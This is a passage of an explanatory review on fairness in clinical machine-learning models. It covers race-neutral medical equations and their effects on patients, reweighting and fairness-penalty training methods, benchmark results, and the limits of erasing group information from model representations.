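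| Disease | Groups compared | Direct effect in the data | Direct effect in the ordinary model | AUROC with the direct effect removed | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Women and men | 0.003 (not significant) | 0.073 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Lupus | Women and men | −0.002 | −0.038 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Type 2 diabetes | White and Black | 0.014 | 0.033 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Schizophrenia | White and Black | 0.018 | 0.120 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

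Fairness through unawareness did poorly on this test. For heart attack, leaving out race and sex reduced the direct effect only from 0.073 to 0.058 and the indirect effect from 0.153 to 0.149. For lupus, the direct effect more than doubled in size, to −0.089. Removing the features in the record that differed most between groups often worked better. For schizophrenia, selecting features that predicted the disease but differed little by race eliminated the direct effect with almost no loss of accuracy. Indirect effects were harder to remove. Cutting the heart attack model's indirect effect to 0.027 lowered its AUROC from 0.81 to 0.70.

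A model that never receives a patient's sex cannot treat identical records differently, so its true direct effect should be zero. The estimate of 0.058 probably arises because Kashyap and colleagues used only the most predictive features in the record, so the influence of the rest was counted as direct. In their simulations with 750 features, the error in the direct effect averaged 11% with 100,000 patients and 46% with 10,000. The increase from the data to the model may also be partly due to the thresholds, which they set to balance sensitivity and specificity. For a rare disease, this usually means flagging many more patients than fall ill, so gaps in flags tend to be larger than gaps in diagnoses.

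The method also assumes that it sorts the variables correctly and that Z captures whatever else links group and outcome. The number of visits stands in for trust in doctors and access to care, which the records don't include. But race can affect how often a patient gets an appointment. If it does, race affects the outcome partly through visits, and calling the effect of visits "spurious" hides part of the disparity.

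Someone still has to decide which routes are unfair, which is hard for a disease like diabetes. For schizophrenia, earlier research found that clinicians overdiagnose Black patients, which is a good reason to block the direct route. Kashyap and colleagues interpret the direct effect for diabetes as overdiagnosis too, but they also cite evidence that the disease is more common among Black Americans, probably for economic reasons. If the records omit those economic factors, their effect will look like a direct effect of race. Blocking the direct route would then lower the predicted risk of people whose actual risk is high, the harm that supporters of race-aware models warn about.

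### Who gained and who lost

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) reports that more and more hospitals and medical specialties are giving up tools that use race. But 42 risk calculators and guidance for 15 medications still used race or ethnicity in March 2025, according to Durham (2025). McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, notes that health systems have adopted even the 2021 kidney equation unevenly.

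In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the new lung equations moved 22.8% of Black patients into a more severe category and 19.3% of White patients into a less severe one. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* followed patients at one centre to see whether the new categories were more accurate. Black patients rated abnormal only by the new equation had a later course similar to that of Black patients rated abnormal by both equations. White patients rated normal only by the new equation resembled those rated normal by both. This is good evidence for the change because it relies on what later happened to patients' lungs, not on either equation.

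A more accurate reading can still cost a patient something. Horsfall and colleagues collected estimates of the consequences:

| Consequence of race-neutral lung equations | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a lung transplant | 4.3 days shorter | 1.1 days longer |
| Eligibility for compensation for lung damage | Doubles | Falls by 25% |
| Disqualification from jobs that require a lung test, such as firefighting | More common | Less common |
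| Surgeons' referrals for lung cancer surgery | Fall from 79% to 53% | No figure reported |

The first three rows come from modelling and the last from surgeons' answers about hypothetical patients, so none of them shows what happened in a clinic. The surgery figure is the most worrying. Surgeons hesitate to remove part of a lung from someone with weak lungs, so the lower reading that helps a patient win compensation can also count against an operation that might cure their cancer. If surgeons' cut-offs developed from the old readings, the cut-offs need revision too.

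The older American heart risk calculator had the opposite problem, since it raised Black patients' estimated risk. Coots and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to the race-free PREVENT equations would make about 17 million American adults ineligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, including a larger share of Black than of White adults. Removing race explains only part of this change, because the older calculator overestimated risk in every group.

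The clearest effect on care comes from kidney transplants. The national transplant network required race-neutral estimates for new registrations from July 2022. From January 2023, hospitals also had to search the old records of Black patients already on the list and credit them with the waiting time they had lost because of the race term. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received a median of 1.7 extra years by June 2025. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues found that, compared with the trend before the policy, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the rate for all other candidates did not change significantly. Rates in both groups then declined gradually at the same pace, so the initial gain remained but did not grow.

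Some patients whom the old equation had delayed could not get a correction. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 of the 274 eligible Black patients received one. Another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, and nine had died. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient* tested the new equation on 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones, and found that it changed drug doses and eligibility very little, despite fears that lower kidney estimates would deprive Black patients of diabetes drugs.

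The transplant correction was itself race-aware. Hospitals needed recorded race to find the patients whom the old equation had delayed, and a race-blind rule for new patients would not have restored lost waiting time to those already on the list. In July 2025 Medicare, the American public insurer, went further than removing race from an equation and stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms, so the mortality ratings for dialysis centres no longer include them. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) warns that thousands of centres could appear better or worse as a result, even if their care stays the same.

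## Reweighting patients and constraining errors during training

A developer can also keep every input and change what training minimises, either by giving some patients more weight or by adding a penalty for unequal results. These methods are most promising when a model performs poorly for a group because the data include too few of its members.

### Why small groups get larger errors

If group g makes up a share p_g of the patients, and the model's average error in that group is L_g, standard training minimises

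Σ_g p_g L_g.

A group that makes up 5% of the patients has only 5% of the weight in this sum, so a slight improvement for everyone else can outweigh a large decline for that group. Such imbalances are common. *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification* included 9,007 people, of whom 6,584 were White, 1,263 African American and 713 Hispanic. Larrazabal and colleagues, cited in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), found that a model often became less accurate for a group when its training data included fewer of that group's X-rays.

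One reason is that a cut-off that suits one group can cause errors in another. Suppose that a blood marker reading of 45 means disease in group B but not in group A, while in both groups everyone above 50 is ill and everyone below 40 is healthy. The data include 900 patients from A, 60 of them with a reading of 45, and 100 patients from B, 10 of them with that reading. A model with a single cut-off must either miss the 10 ill patients in B or raise 60 false alarms in A. Standard training minimizes total errors, so it produces the model that misses the 10 patients in B.

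The other reason is a shortage of examples. The number of ill patients in a group matters more here than the group's size. *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (Zhang, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) includes HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 skin images, among its datasets. HAM10000 has 1,054 images of women aged 40 or under, 6.3% of which show a malignant lesion, and 2,342 images of men over 60, 37.7% of which do. A model can learn from about 66 images of cancer in the younger women and 883 in the older men.

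### What extra weight can and cannot add

Resampling shows a model the same patients several times, while reweighting multiplies the model's error on each patient by a chosen number. For two groups, *FairTune* (2025), a study of heart-rate prediction from optical pulse sensors, uses the weight 1 / (2f_g), where f_g is the group's share of the data. In the blood marker example, patients in A get a weight of 0.56 and patients in B a weight of 5. The 10 misses in B at the old cut-off now count as 50 errors, and the 60 false alarms in A at a lower one count as 33, so training lowers the cut-off. The model then finds every ill patient in B, but it makes 60 errors instead of 10. A clinic may welcome this if a miss does more than six times the harm of a false alarm.

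Giving images more weight does not add missing examples. If one in fifty cancers in young women has an unusual appearance, there is a 26% chance that none of the 66 images shows it, and in that case extra weight will not help. Weights also lose their effect in a network large enough to fit every training label perfectly, because an error of zero stays zero whatever its weight.

Some weights depend on the label as well as the group. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of treatment for opioid addiction, tests the best-known version, called reweighing. The standard formula is

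w(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y).

The numerator is the share of patients who would be in group g with label y if illness were unrelated to group, and the denominator is the share who actually are. The table applies the formula to the earlier example in which a disease is three times as common in group A.

| | Patients | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, ill | 300 | 0.67 | 200 |
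| Group A, healthy | 700 | 1.14 | 800 |
| Group B, ill | 100 | 2.00 | 200 |
| Group B, healthy | 900 | 0.89 | 800 |

After reweighing, 20% of each group appears to be ill. This may help if doctors missed many cases in B, but if the labels are right, it distorts the predicted risks. For patients whose true risk is 20%, a model that can tell the groups apart and fits the reweighed data well will predict a risk of 13% in A and 36% in B. Reweighing therefore relies on each patient's label being correct but removes the difference in illness rates between the groups.

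*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) uses the weight 1 / P(G = g | Y = y), which also makes the groups equal in size. The reweighted model passed the study's fairness tests without losing predictive performance. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) searches for weights with a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of weights, keeps those that produce the best models and recombines them. On eleven public datasets, two of them medical, the evolved weights could produce better trade-offs between fairness and predictive performance than equal weights or weights calculated from the data, though the benefit depended on the fairness objective.

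Reweighting can narrow the gap in miss rates between two groups while increasing missed cases in one of them. The simulation study *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) measures this by multiplying the change in a group's miss rate by the share of the group that is ill, which gives the additional missed cases per 10,000 members. Suppose reweighting lowers the miss rate in group B from 35% to 31% but raises it in group A from 20% to 26%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 5, and six of those ten points come from the higher miss rate in A. If 30% of A and 10% of B are ill, the model misses 180 more cases per 10,000 people in A and 40 fewer per 10,000 in B.

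### A penalty on unequal errors

Developers who want equal error rates can add the inequality to the quantity that training minimises. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, write the objective as

average prediction error + λR,

where R measures how far the model is from meeting the criterion, and λ sets how much that matters. Sensitivity is awkward to use for R because it changes only when a patient crosses the threshold, and training works by small adjustments. One alternative is to compare average scores. For equal opportunity, this gives

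R = Σ_g (m_g − m)²,

where m_g is the average score of the ill patients in group g and m is the average for all ill patients. Equalized odds adds the same sum for healthy patients.

Suppose ill patients score 0.70 on average in group A and 0.50 in group B, and three-quarters of the ill patients belong to A. The overall average is 0.65, so the penalty R = 0.05² + 0.15² = 0.025. Raising B's average to 0.70 would reduce R to zero, and so would lowering A's to 0.50, though only the first change improves the predictions. Only the prediction error term penalizes lowering A's scores, and its relative weight shrinks as λ grows.

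This objective uses the recorded labels both to measure prediction error and to sort patients into ill and healthy. If the penalty is for demographic parity instead, only the prediction error depends on the labels.

### Constraints that become weights

A developer may prefer to state the largest acceptable gap and let training find the necessary penalty. For equal opportunity, the problem is to

minimise err(h) subject to |sens_A(h) − sens_B(h)| ≤ ε,

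where err(h) is the share of patients for whom model h is wrong, and sens_A and sens_B are its sensitivities in the two groups. Agarwal and colleagues proposed a way to solve such problems in 2018. They called it a reduction because it turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary weighted ones.

The procedure starts with standard training. If the model's sensitivity is too low in group B, the program sets a price μ on the gap and trains again to minimise

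err(h) + μ(sens_A(h) − sens_B(h) − ε).

It then measures the new gap, raises or lowers μ, and repeats. The result is usually a random mixture of the models trained along the way, so two identical patients could get different predictions unless the developer picks a single model.

The multiplier μ changes how much weight each missed case gets in training. In the example with 2,000 patients, of whom 300 are ill in A and 100 in B, each mistake adds 1/2,000 to err(h). Each missed case also lowers sensitivity, by 1/300 in A and 1/100 in B. With μ = 0.05, a missed case therefore has a weight of 2 in B and two-thirds in A. These happen to be the weights that reweighing gave the ill patients, but here they come from a measured gap in sensitivity, and healthy patients keep a weight of 1. If μ rises above 0.15, the weight on ill patients in A becomes negative, so missing them improves the training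 objective.

The method treats the labels as correct. If the records omit B's atypical cases, the program still stops once sensitivity is equal among the patients whom doctors diagnosed.

### Training for the worst-off group

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, drops the goal of equality and tries to make the worst group's result as good as possible. Its objective is

minimise max_g L_g,

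where L_g is again the average error in group g. By this standard, sensitivities of 80% and 90% are better than 75% and 75%.

The algorithm gives each group a weight, q_g. After each batch of patients, it multiplies q_g by exp(ηL_g), where L_g is the group's error and η controls how fast the weights change. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the model using the weighted errors. If two groups start with equal weights and errors of 0.3 and 0.6, and η is 1, the weights become 0.43 and 0.57. The group with the higher error keeps gaining weight until the model improves on it or does worse on another group.

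GroupDRO depends on the labels being about equally reliable in every group. When a label is wrong, a correct prediction counts as an error, so a badly labelled group may keep the highest weight while the model learns the labelling mistakes. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues found wrong labels in the MIMIC chest X-rays. A radiologist read 1,200 reports that an automatic program had labelled "no finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of those labels. Label accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was worst for patients over 80, and the models also performed poorly for older patients. GroupDRO would therefore tend to give the most weight to the patients with the least reliable labels.

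### Three benchmarks

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah ran the first large test of fairness penalties on health records. They used data on 198,644 patients from Stanford's hospitals, about 8.1 million from American insurance claims and 26,170 from intensive care in Boston. The models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. The researchers tried six penalties, each at ten strengths, on 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute.

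With few exceptions, penalties for violating equalized odds and equal opportunity made the models steadily worse for every group as the penalty strength λ increased, and they generally harmed calibration too. In predicting readmission, the penalty meant to reduce unequal opportunity between men and women instead increased the measured violation from 0.0056 to 0.0069 at the highest strength.

Demographic parity penalties had more varied effects, including a notable improvement in the Stanford readmission model. Without a penalty, the model's AUROC was 0.66 for Black patients and 0.71 for White patients. The penalty raised the figure for Black patients to 0.69. The data included only about 450 readmissions of Black patients and more than half a million possible features, so the penalty may have helped by discouraging the model from fitting chance patterns. With so many combinations tested,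 some gains could also be due to luck. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah acknowledge that explicit constraints might have reduced accuracy less than their penalties did.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues tested nine methods on two chest X-ray collections, using models that detect a collapsed lung, a fracture or the absence of any finding. They trained five models at each setting and chose the settings that gave the worst-off group the highest AUROC. No method, including GroupDRO, did better for that group than resampling the data so that all groups were the same size. Resampling sometimes improved on standard training. Three methods that added a penalty achieved equalized odds when the penalty's weight, λ, was large, but only by making results worse for every group, an extreme form of levelling down.

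In the broadest of the three comparisons, *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 models on ten imaging datasets, including X-rays, brain scans, and photographs of skin and eyes. They compared standard training with ten alternatives on overall AUROC, the AUROC of the worst-off group, and the gap between the best and worst groups. No alternative was significantly better than standard training on any of these measures, whether the test images came from the same source as the training data or a different one.

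How the researchers chose among finished models mattered more. Developers usually train many versions and keep the one with the best overall result. When Zong and colleagues instead kept the version with the best result for the worst-off group, results for that group improved significantly, with no significant loss of overall accuracy. This takes almost no extra work, and any hospital with labels it trusts can do it.

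MEDFAIR is strong evidence against a general-purpose fix, but it doesn't show that every method fails everywhere. Its statistical test compared the methods' ranks, so it ignored the size of any improvement, and three of the ten datasets had fewer than 400 images. Zong and colleagues also point out that each method targets a particular problem. Resampling, for example, addresses unequal group sizes, but clinical data often have wrong labels too.

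### Recent successes and failures

Some newer methods have reportedly improved performance for disadvantaged groups without making the model worse overall. *Equitable artificial intelligence for glaucoma screening with fair identity normalization* (2025) adjusts the features inside a network so that they have similar importance across groups. For a model that detects glaucoma from eye scans, this raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.82 for Black patients and from 0.82 to 0.85 overall. A separate version for ethnic groups raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.79 for Hispanic patients.

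*FairMed-VLM* reports that a fairness objective, together with other changes to training, raised average accuracy on six imaging benchmarks from 73.1% to 78.3%. The gap in demographic parity fell from 14.2% to 6.2%, but this drop is harder to interpret because demographic parity does not measure missed diagnoses.

Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, had less success. They studied networks that clean up noisy X-rays and MRI scans before a second model makes the diagnosis. Cleaning the images sometimes widened gaps between men and women, but the changes were modest compared with the bias already in the diagnostic models. The researchers tried reweighting and an equalized-odds penalty while retraining only the first network, and both had limited effect. This would be expected if most of the bias lies in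 the diagnostic model, which they left unchanged.

### The missed-diagnosis result of August 2026

Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (August 2026) presented CMAC-MMD as refuting the idea that fairness must reduce accuracy. The underlying paper, by Zhang, Dunn and colleagues, applies the method to vision-language models, which match an image to a written description such as a diagnosis. For each image, the method calculates how much better the correct description fits than the closest wrong one. Training then adds a penalty if the distribution of these margins differs between subgroups. The model needs patients' age, sex or race only during training.

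On HAM10000, the method reduced the largest gap in sensitivity between any two subgroups from 0.50 under standard training to 0.26, while AUROC rose from 0.94 to 0.97. For glaucoma, the gap fell from 0.41 to 0.31, and AUROC barely changed (0.71 to 0.72). The method also narrowed the gap on a separate collection of skin images.

The details of the test make the result less impressive. Plain reweighting also reached an AUROC of 0.97 on HAM10000, with a gap of 0.28. The skin data grouped patients only by age and sex, so the test cannot show whether the method helps people with darker skin. According to the paper's counts, some subgroups in the test set also had very few cancers.

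| Subgroup | Cancers in the test set | Missed after standard training | Missed with CMAC-MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, 40 and under | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Women, 41 to 60 | 55 | 6 | 3 |
| Women, over 60 | 67 | 12 | 9 |
| Men, 40 and under | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Men, 41 to 60 | 66 | 10 | 9 |
| Men, over 60 | 170 | 28 | 21 |

Detecting or missing one cancer changes the sensitivity for the youngest men by 12.5 percentage points, so a difference of 0.02 between CMAC-MMD and reweighting means little. In the headline figures, the largest gap fell from 0.50 to 0.26, but the counts imply a fall from 0.28 to 0.20. For glaucoma, the counts imply that the gap rose slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32, and the improved model still missed 521 of 721 cases.

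The improvement in the skin results is still real. The model missed fewer cancers in every subgroup, 46 in total compared with 64. The setting was favourable, though, because some subgroups were small and the diagnoses were far more reliable than the automatic labels on chest X-rays. The evidence supports trying such methods, starting with reweighting, where good labels exist but some groups have few patients.

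### Gaps that better training cannot close

*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) compares reweighting with fairness constraints on simulated non-medical data. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) uses synthetic data to study different types of bias in isolation, and separately identifies cases where fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

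The limits of changing how a model is trained are clearest with historical bias, because no choice of weights or penalties can undo the harm that made one group sicker. Suppose a simulation gives groups A and B a 10% risk of lung disease, then adds pollution that raises group B's risk to 20%. The labels are correct and the groups are the same size. Reweighing makes the disease look equally common in both groups in the training data, at 15%, but patients in group B are still twice as likely to be ill.

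Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* that gaps can persist even without historical injustice or faulty labels. One theorem concerns diseases that are harder to detect in some patients. If even the best possible model misdiagnoses 20% of one group, then any model with equal error rates must misdiagnose at least 20% of all patients, however easy the others are to diagnose.

Another theorem, by Than, covers small samples. For problems where a perfect model exists and every label is correct, it proves a lower bound of 1/4 on the ratio between the groups' errors that any training method can guarantee. A ratio of 1 would mean equal errors, so the theorem doesn't prove that a gap must appear, although Than interprets it as showing unavoidable disparity. Small samples are still a practical concern because the training data for a small group may not include the rarer forms of a disease.

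Than's remaining result is that a model too simple to represent the right rule for a group will do badly on that group however much data it has. In the blood marker example, a model with a single cut-off would still make errors at a reading of 45 even with data from a million more patients, and reweighting can only determine which group those errors affect. A model with one cut-off for each group would make no errors, but it would have to be given each patient's group or be able to infer it.

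## Erasing group information from a model's internal representation

Developers can respond to unequal errors by giving a model each patient's group or by preventing it from inferring the group. Deleting race from the inputs doesn't prevent this inference, because other variables and the image itself carry the same information. Some developers therefore try to remove group information from the model's internal representation of each patient. If the representation contains nothing about the group, no later step can use group membership as a shortcut or repeat a labelling error that affects only one group.

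Most of these methods train a model on two goals at once, as *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) explains. One term in the objective rewards accurate predictions, and the other penalises information about the group in the representation. The methods differ mainly in how they measure that information.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training uses a network with three parts. An extractor turns a patient's data into a representation, z. A classifier predicts disease from z, and an adversary tries to predict the patient's group from z. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, give the usual objective, which in words is

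error in predicting disease − λ × error in predicting the group.

The extractor and classifier try to make this quantity small, while the adversary tries to make it large. Training repeats three steps:

1. The extractor computes z for a batch of patients, and the other two parts make their predictions.
2. The adversary adjusts its weights to predict the group better.
3. The classifier and extractor adjust theirs to predict disease better, and the extractor also shifts in whatever direction makes the adversary worse.

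If this succeeds, the adversary ends up guessing. The number λ sets how much predictive accuracy the developer will give up for that.

*Provably Fair Representations* (2017) explains why an adversary's failure to identify patients' groups matters for decisions. The model in the worked example flags 31% of group A and 17% of group B. Given only the flags, a program that labels flagged patients A and the rest B is correct for 31% of A and 83% of B, an average of 57%. Any gap in flagging rates therefore lets some program beat 50%, so if no program can, the rates are equal. But this guarantee requires even the best possible program to fail, and the adversary used in training may be much weaker.

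### Matching the groups directly

Distribution matching needs no adversary. During training, the program compares the representations of the two groups in each batch and adds a penalty for any difference. Comparing averages is not enough. If z is 0.5 for everyone in A, while half of B has 0 and the other half 1, both averages are 0.5, but each person's group can still be read from z. The average of z² does differ, at 0.25 in A and 0.5 in B.

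The usual remedy, maximum mean discrepancy, first expands z into a long list of nonlinear features, φ(z), and then penalises

‖average of φ(z) in A − average of φ(z) in B‖².

With a suitable list, this is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In practice, the program estimates it from small batches.

Related methods find the directions in which the groups differ and delete them. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier methods guarantee erasure only against limited types of test, such as linear or quadratic formulas. Its method computes each group's average in an expanded feature space and removes the directions along which the averages differ. The method's broadest guarantee still depends on a simplifying assumption about how group membership alters the features.

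### Two kinds of invariance

Erasure can aim for marginal invariance, which means that the representation z has the same distribution in every group, so P(z | G = a) does not depend on a. It can instead aim for class-conditional invariance, which requires the same distribution across groups only among patients with the same label, so P(z | Y = y, G = a) does not depend on a, separately for y = 1 and y = 0.

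The model calculates its flag, D, from its internal representation, z, alone. If z has the same distribution in both groups, D does too, which is demographic parity. If z has the same distribution among ill patients in both groups, the same share of ill patients is flagged in each group, so sensitivity is equal. If z also has the same distribution among healthy patients in both groups, false positive rates are equal too. Equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates together are called equalized odds.

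Suppose the representation in the worked example is a single number, 1 for flagged patients and 0 for the others. In both groups, 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have a 1, so class-conditional invariance holds. Marginal invariance fails because 31% of group A and 17% of group B have a 1. Removing that difference would mean changing a model that has the same error rates in both groups.

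For the class-conditional version, Zhao and colleagues train two adversaries, one only on patients labeled ill and the other only on patients labeled healthy, so the method depends on the labels. If doctors missed many cases in group B, those cases go to the healthy-patient adversary, and the extractor learns to make them resemble healthy patients in group A.

Class-conditional invariance can also hide differences in severity. Suppose half of A's ill patients have advanced disease, compared with a quarter of B's. The representation must have the same distribution among ill patients in both groups, so it cannot record severity accurately in both. Parikh and colleagues warn that the same value of z would then stand for a different severity in each group.

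### The cost of flagging both groups equally

Marginal invariance involves a tradeoff with accuracy, which Zhao and Gordon (2019) calculated exactly in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. Let π_A and π_B be the shares of groups A and B who are ill, e_A and e_B the shares the model misclassifies, and q the share it flags, which demographic parity makes the same in both groups.

If 30% of a group is ill and the model flags 20%, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. In general, e_A ≥ |π_A − q| and e_B ≥ |π_B − q|. The distance from π_A to π_B cannot exceed the distance from π_A to q plus the distance from q to π_B, so

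e_A + e_B ≥ |π_A − π_B|.

In the worked example, 300 of 1,000 patients in A are ill and 100 of 1,000 in B, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. Even a model that could diagnose everyone perfectly would have to make 200 errors to flag both groups at the same rate. It could flag 300 people in each group and raise 200 false alarms in B, or flag 100 in each and miss 200 cases in A. If it flagged 200 in each, it would miss 100 cases in A and raise 100 false alarms in B.

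The example's actual model misclassifies 13% of group A and 11% of group B. These error rates add up to 24 points, so the bound alone does not prove that parity would make the model less accurate. In practice it would, because the wrong flags can't be told apart from the correct ones. Withdrawing 140 of A's 310 flags at random would match B's 170, but it would also raise A's error rate from 13% to about 21% and cut its sensitivity from 80% to 44%.

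The bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. Suppose B makes up only 5% of patients and the otherwise perfect model flags 30% of each group. All the errors then fall on B, where 20% of patients get a false alarm. The overall error rate is only 1%, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice.

Class-conditional invariance avoids the bound because it lets the model flag a larger share of the group with more illness. If parity holds only approximately, the bound falls by the remaining difference in flagging rates between the groups.

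### The futility theorem

The error bound applies when one group is ill more often. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, proved a broader result about marginal invariance that gives no minimum number of errors but covers other kinds of bias as well. Erasure cannot both work and do no harm if the test patients come from the same distribution as the training patients. The proof has four premises:

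1. An image contains disease features, which the disease causes, and group features, which group membership causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these are the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin.
2. A dataset counts as unbiased if the group features don't help to predict the label once the disease features are known.
3. Standard training encodes whatever helps to predict the labels and ignores everything else.
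4. A representation that is independent of the group cannot depend on group features.

Jones and colleagues call erasure effective if it removes group information that standard training would have encoded. By the third premise, standard training encodes group features only if they help to predict the labels, so erasure can be effective only if the training data are biased. They call erasure harmless if the erased representation predicts the test labels as well as the whole image could. By the fourth premise, that representation lacks the group features, so erasure can be harmless only if the test data are unbiased, meaning those features would not have helped. Erasure therefore cannot be both effective and harmless when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

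The third premise can fail if there are too few patients, since a model may then encode group features that only appear useful. Jones and colleagues accept that erasure might help here by discouraging the model from learning chance patterns, but doubt that it matters for large networks trained on large datasets. Erasure may matter more for small patient groups, just as the parity penalty improved Stanford's readmission model for Black patients.

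The proof also does not account for disease features revealing the group, as they do whenever one group is ill more often, but its conclusion still holds. If a representation with group information erased predicts the label as well as the image does, it determines each patient's risk, so risk must have the same distribution in both groups. Standard training that kept only what determines risk would then have encoded nothing about the group, so there would be nothing to erase.

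A more serious limitation for clinical use is that "harm" here means worse prediction of the recorded labels. If doctors missed a quarter of B's cases in both the training and test data, a model that repeats their misses would score better than one that gives B's patients their true risk. Erasure could therefore do worse on a hospital's own records and still be better for patients. Showing this would require unbiased test data, and as Jones and colleagues observe, anyone who had such data could train on them and would not need erasure.

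### When erasure helps

The theorem leaves open whether erasure helps a model trained on biased data and used on unbiased data. Jones and colleagues tested this with 660 training runs across eleven combinations of medical image dataset and patient attribute. In their first experiment, which used unaltered images for both training and testing, adversarial erasure matched standard training at best and often lowered accuracy in both groups. This fits the earlier benchmarks, in which no method reliably beat standard training.

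They then altered the training data for one group by blurring the images of half its ill patients, removing half its ill patients, or relabelling half of them as healthy. They tested on the original images. Erasure helped most with the blurred images, where it improved accuracy for the affected group if the group was easy to identify from the image. It gave little benefit with the other two biases. If the group was hard to identify, erasure made results substantially worse for both groups, perhaps because the features that revealed the group were entangled with those that revealed the disease.

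The weak result for mislabelled patients is disappointing, because hiding the group should let patients with missed diagnoses benefit from the other group's correct labels. The successes came from chest X-rays, the only images in the study from which every attribute was easy to predict, so they may not extend to other scans.

### How much erasure methods erase

In experiments from September 2026, Parikh and colleagues compared both kinds of invariance on five non-medical datasets and on two chest X-ray tasks, detecting edema (fluid in the lungs) and an enlarged heart. To widen the difference in prevalence, they removed half the positive cases from the group that had fewer. Their main comparison used fair normalizing flows, a matching method that models each group's distribution explicitly. The table gives results for predicting high-level occupations in Dutch census data and for the two X-ray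 tasks, with women and men as the groups. The calibration gap is the difference between women and men in how far the average predicted risk was from the actual rate.

| Task | Training | AUROC for predicting sex | AUROC for the task | Gap in share flagged | Gap in error rates | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | Standard | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| | Marginal | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
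| | Class-conditional | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Edema | Standard | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| | Marginal | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| | Class-conditional | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart | Standard | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| | Marginal | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| | Class-conditional | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

No method in the main comparison erased group information completely. On the X-rays, a new classifier could still predict sex from the altered representations with an AUROC of at least 0.60.

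Adversarial training, the more popular approach, erased hardly any group information. Across eight adversary strengths and five repeats, the researchers could still recover sex from the X-ray representations, typically with an AUROC of about 0.95. Gaps in error rates shrank anyway, from 0.10 to 0.03 for edema. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that the information was erased, and Parikh and colleagues suggest that some earlier reports of successful erasure may reflect a general steadying effect on training.

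The researchers also tried 51 configurations of various methods on the edema task. Maximum mean discrepancy nearly hid sex when it compressed the representation to two numbers, but diagnostic AUROC fell from 0.84 with standard training to between 0.80 and 0.82. One projection method passed linear tests, but nonlinear tests still recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.83 or more. A developer who runs only a single simple test could easily miss leftover group information.

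Incomplete erasure is a particular problem when others reuse a representation for new tasks. If the representation had exactly the same distribution in every group, any model built on it would satisfy demographic parity. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) found that, on a health dataset, supposedly fair representations could produce larger parity gaps than the unfair baseline when used to predict an outcome only weakly related to the one used in training.

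### Why the census and the X-rays gave different results

Marginal erasure roughly halved the gap in error rates on the X-ray tasks, but raised it from 0.05 to 0.31 on the Dutch data and also increased it on three of the other four non-medical datasets. Differences in prevalence explain much of this contrast. In the Dutch data, about 20% of women and 62% of men had a high-level occupation, so if a model predicts one at the same rate for both groups, their error rates must total at least 42 percentage points. For edema, prevalence was 21% in women and 31% in men, so the minimum is only 10 points.

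The models also began with different amounts of information about sex beyond what their tasks required. A perfect predictor of the Dutch outcome would reveal sex with an AUROC of 0.71, because the outcome is more common in men. The standard model's AUROC was not much higher, at 0.77, so erasing information about sex also erased most of the model's information about occupation. A perfect edema detector would reveal sex with an AUROC of only 0.55, compared with 0.98 for the standard edema model. Most of that model's information about sex was unnecessary for the diagnosis, and removing it reduced accuracy only slightly.

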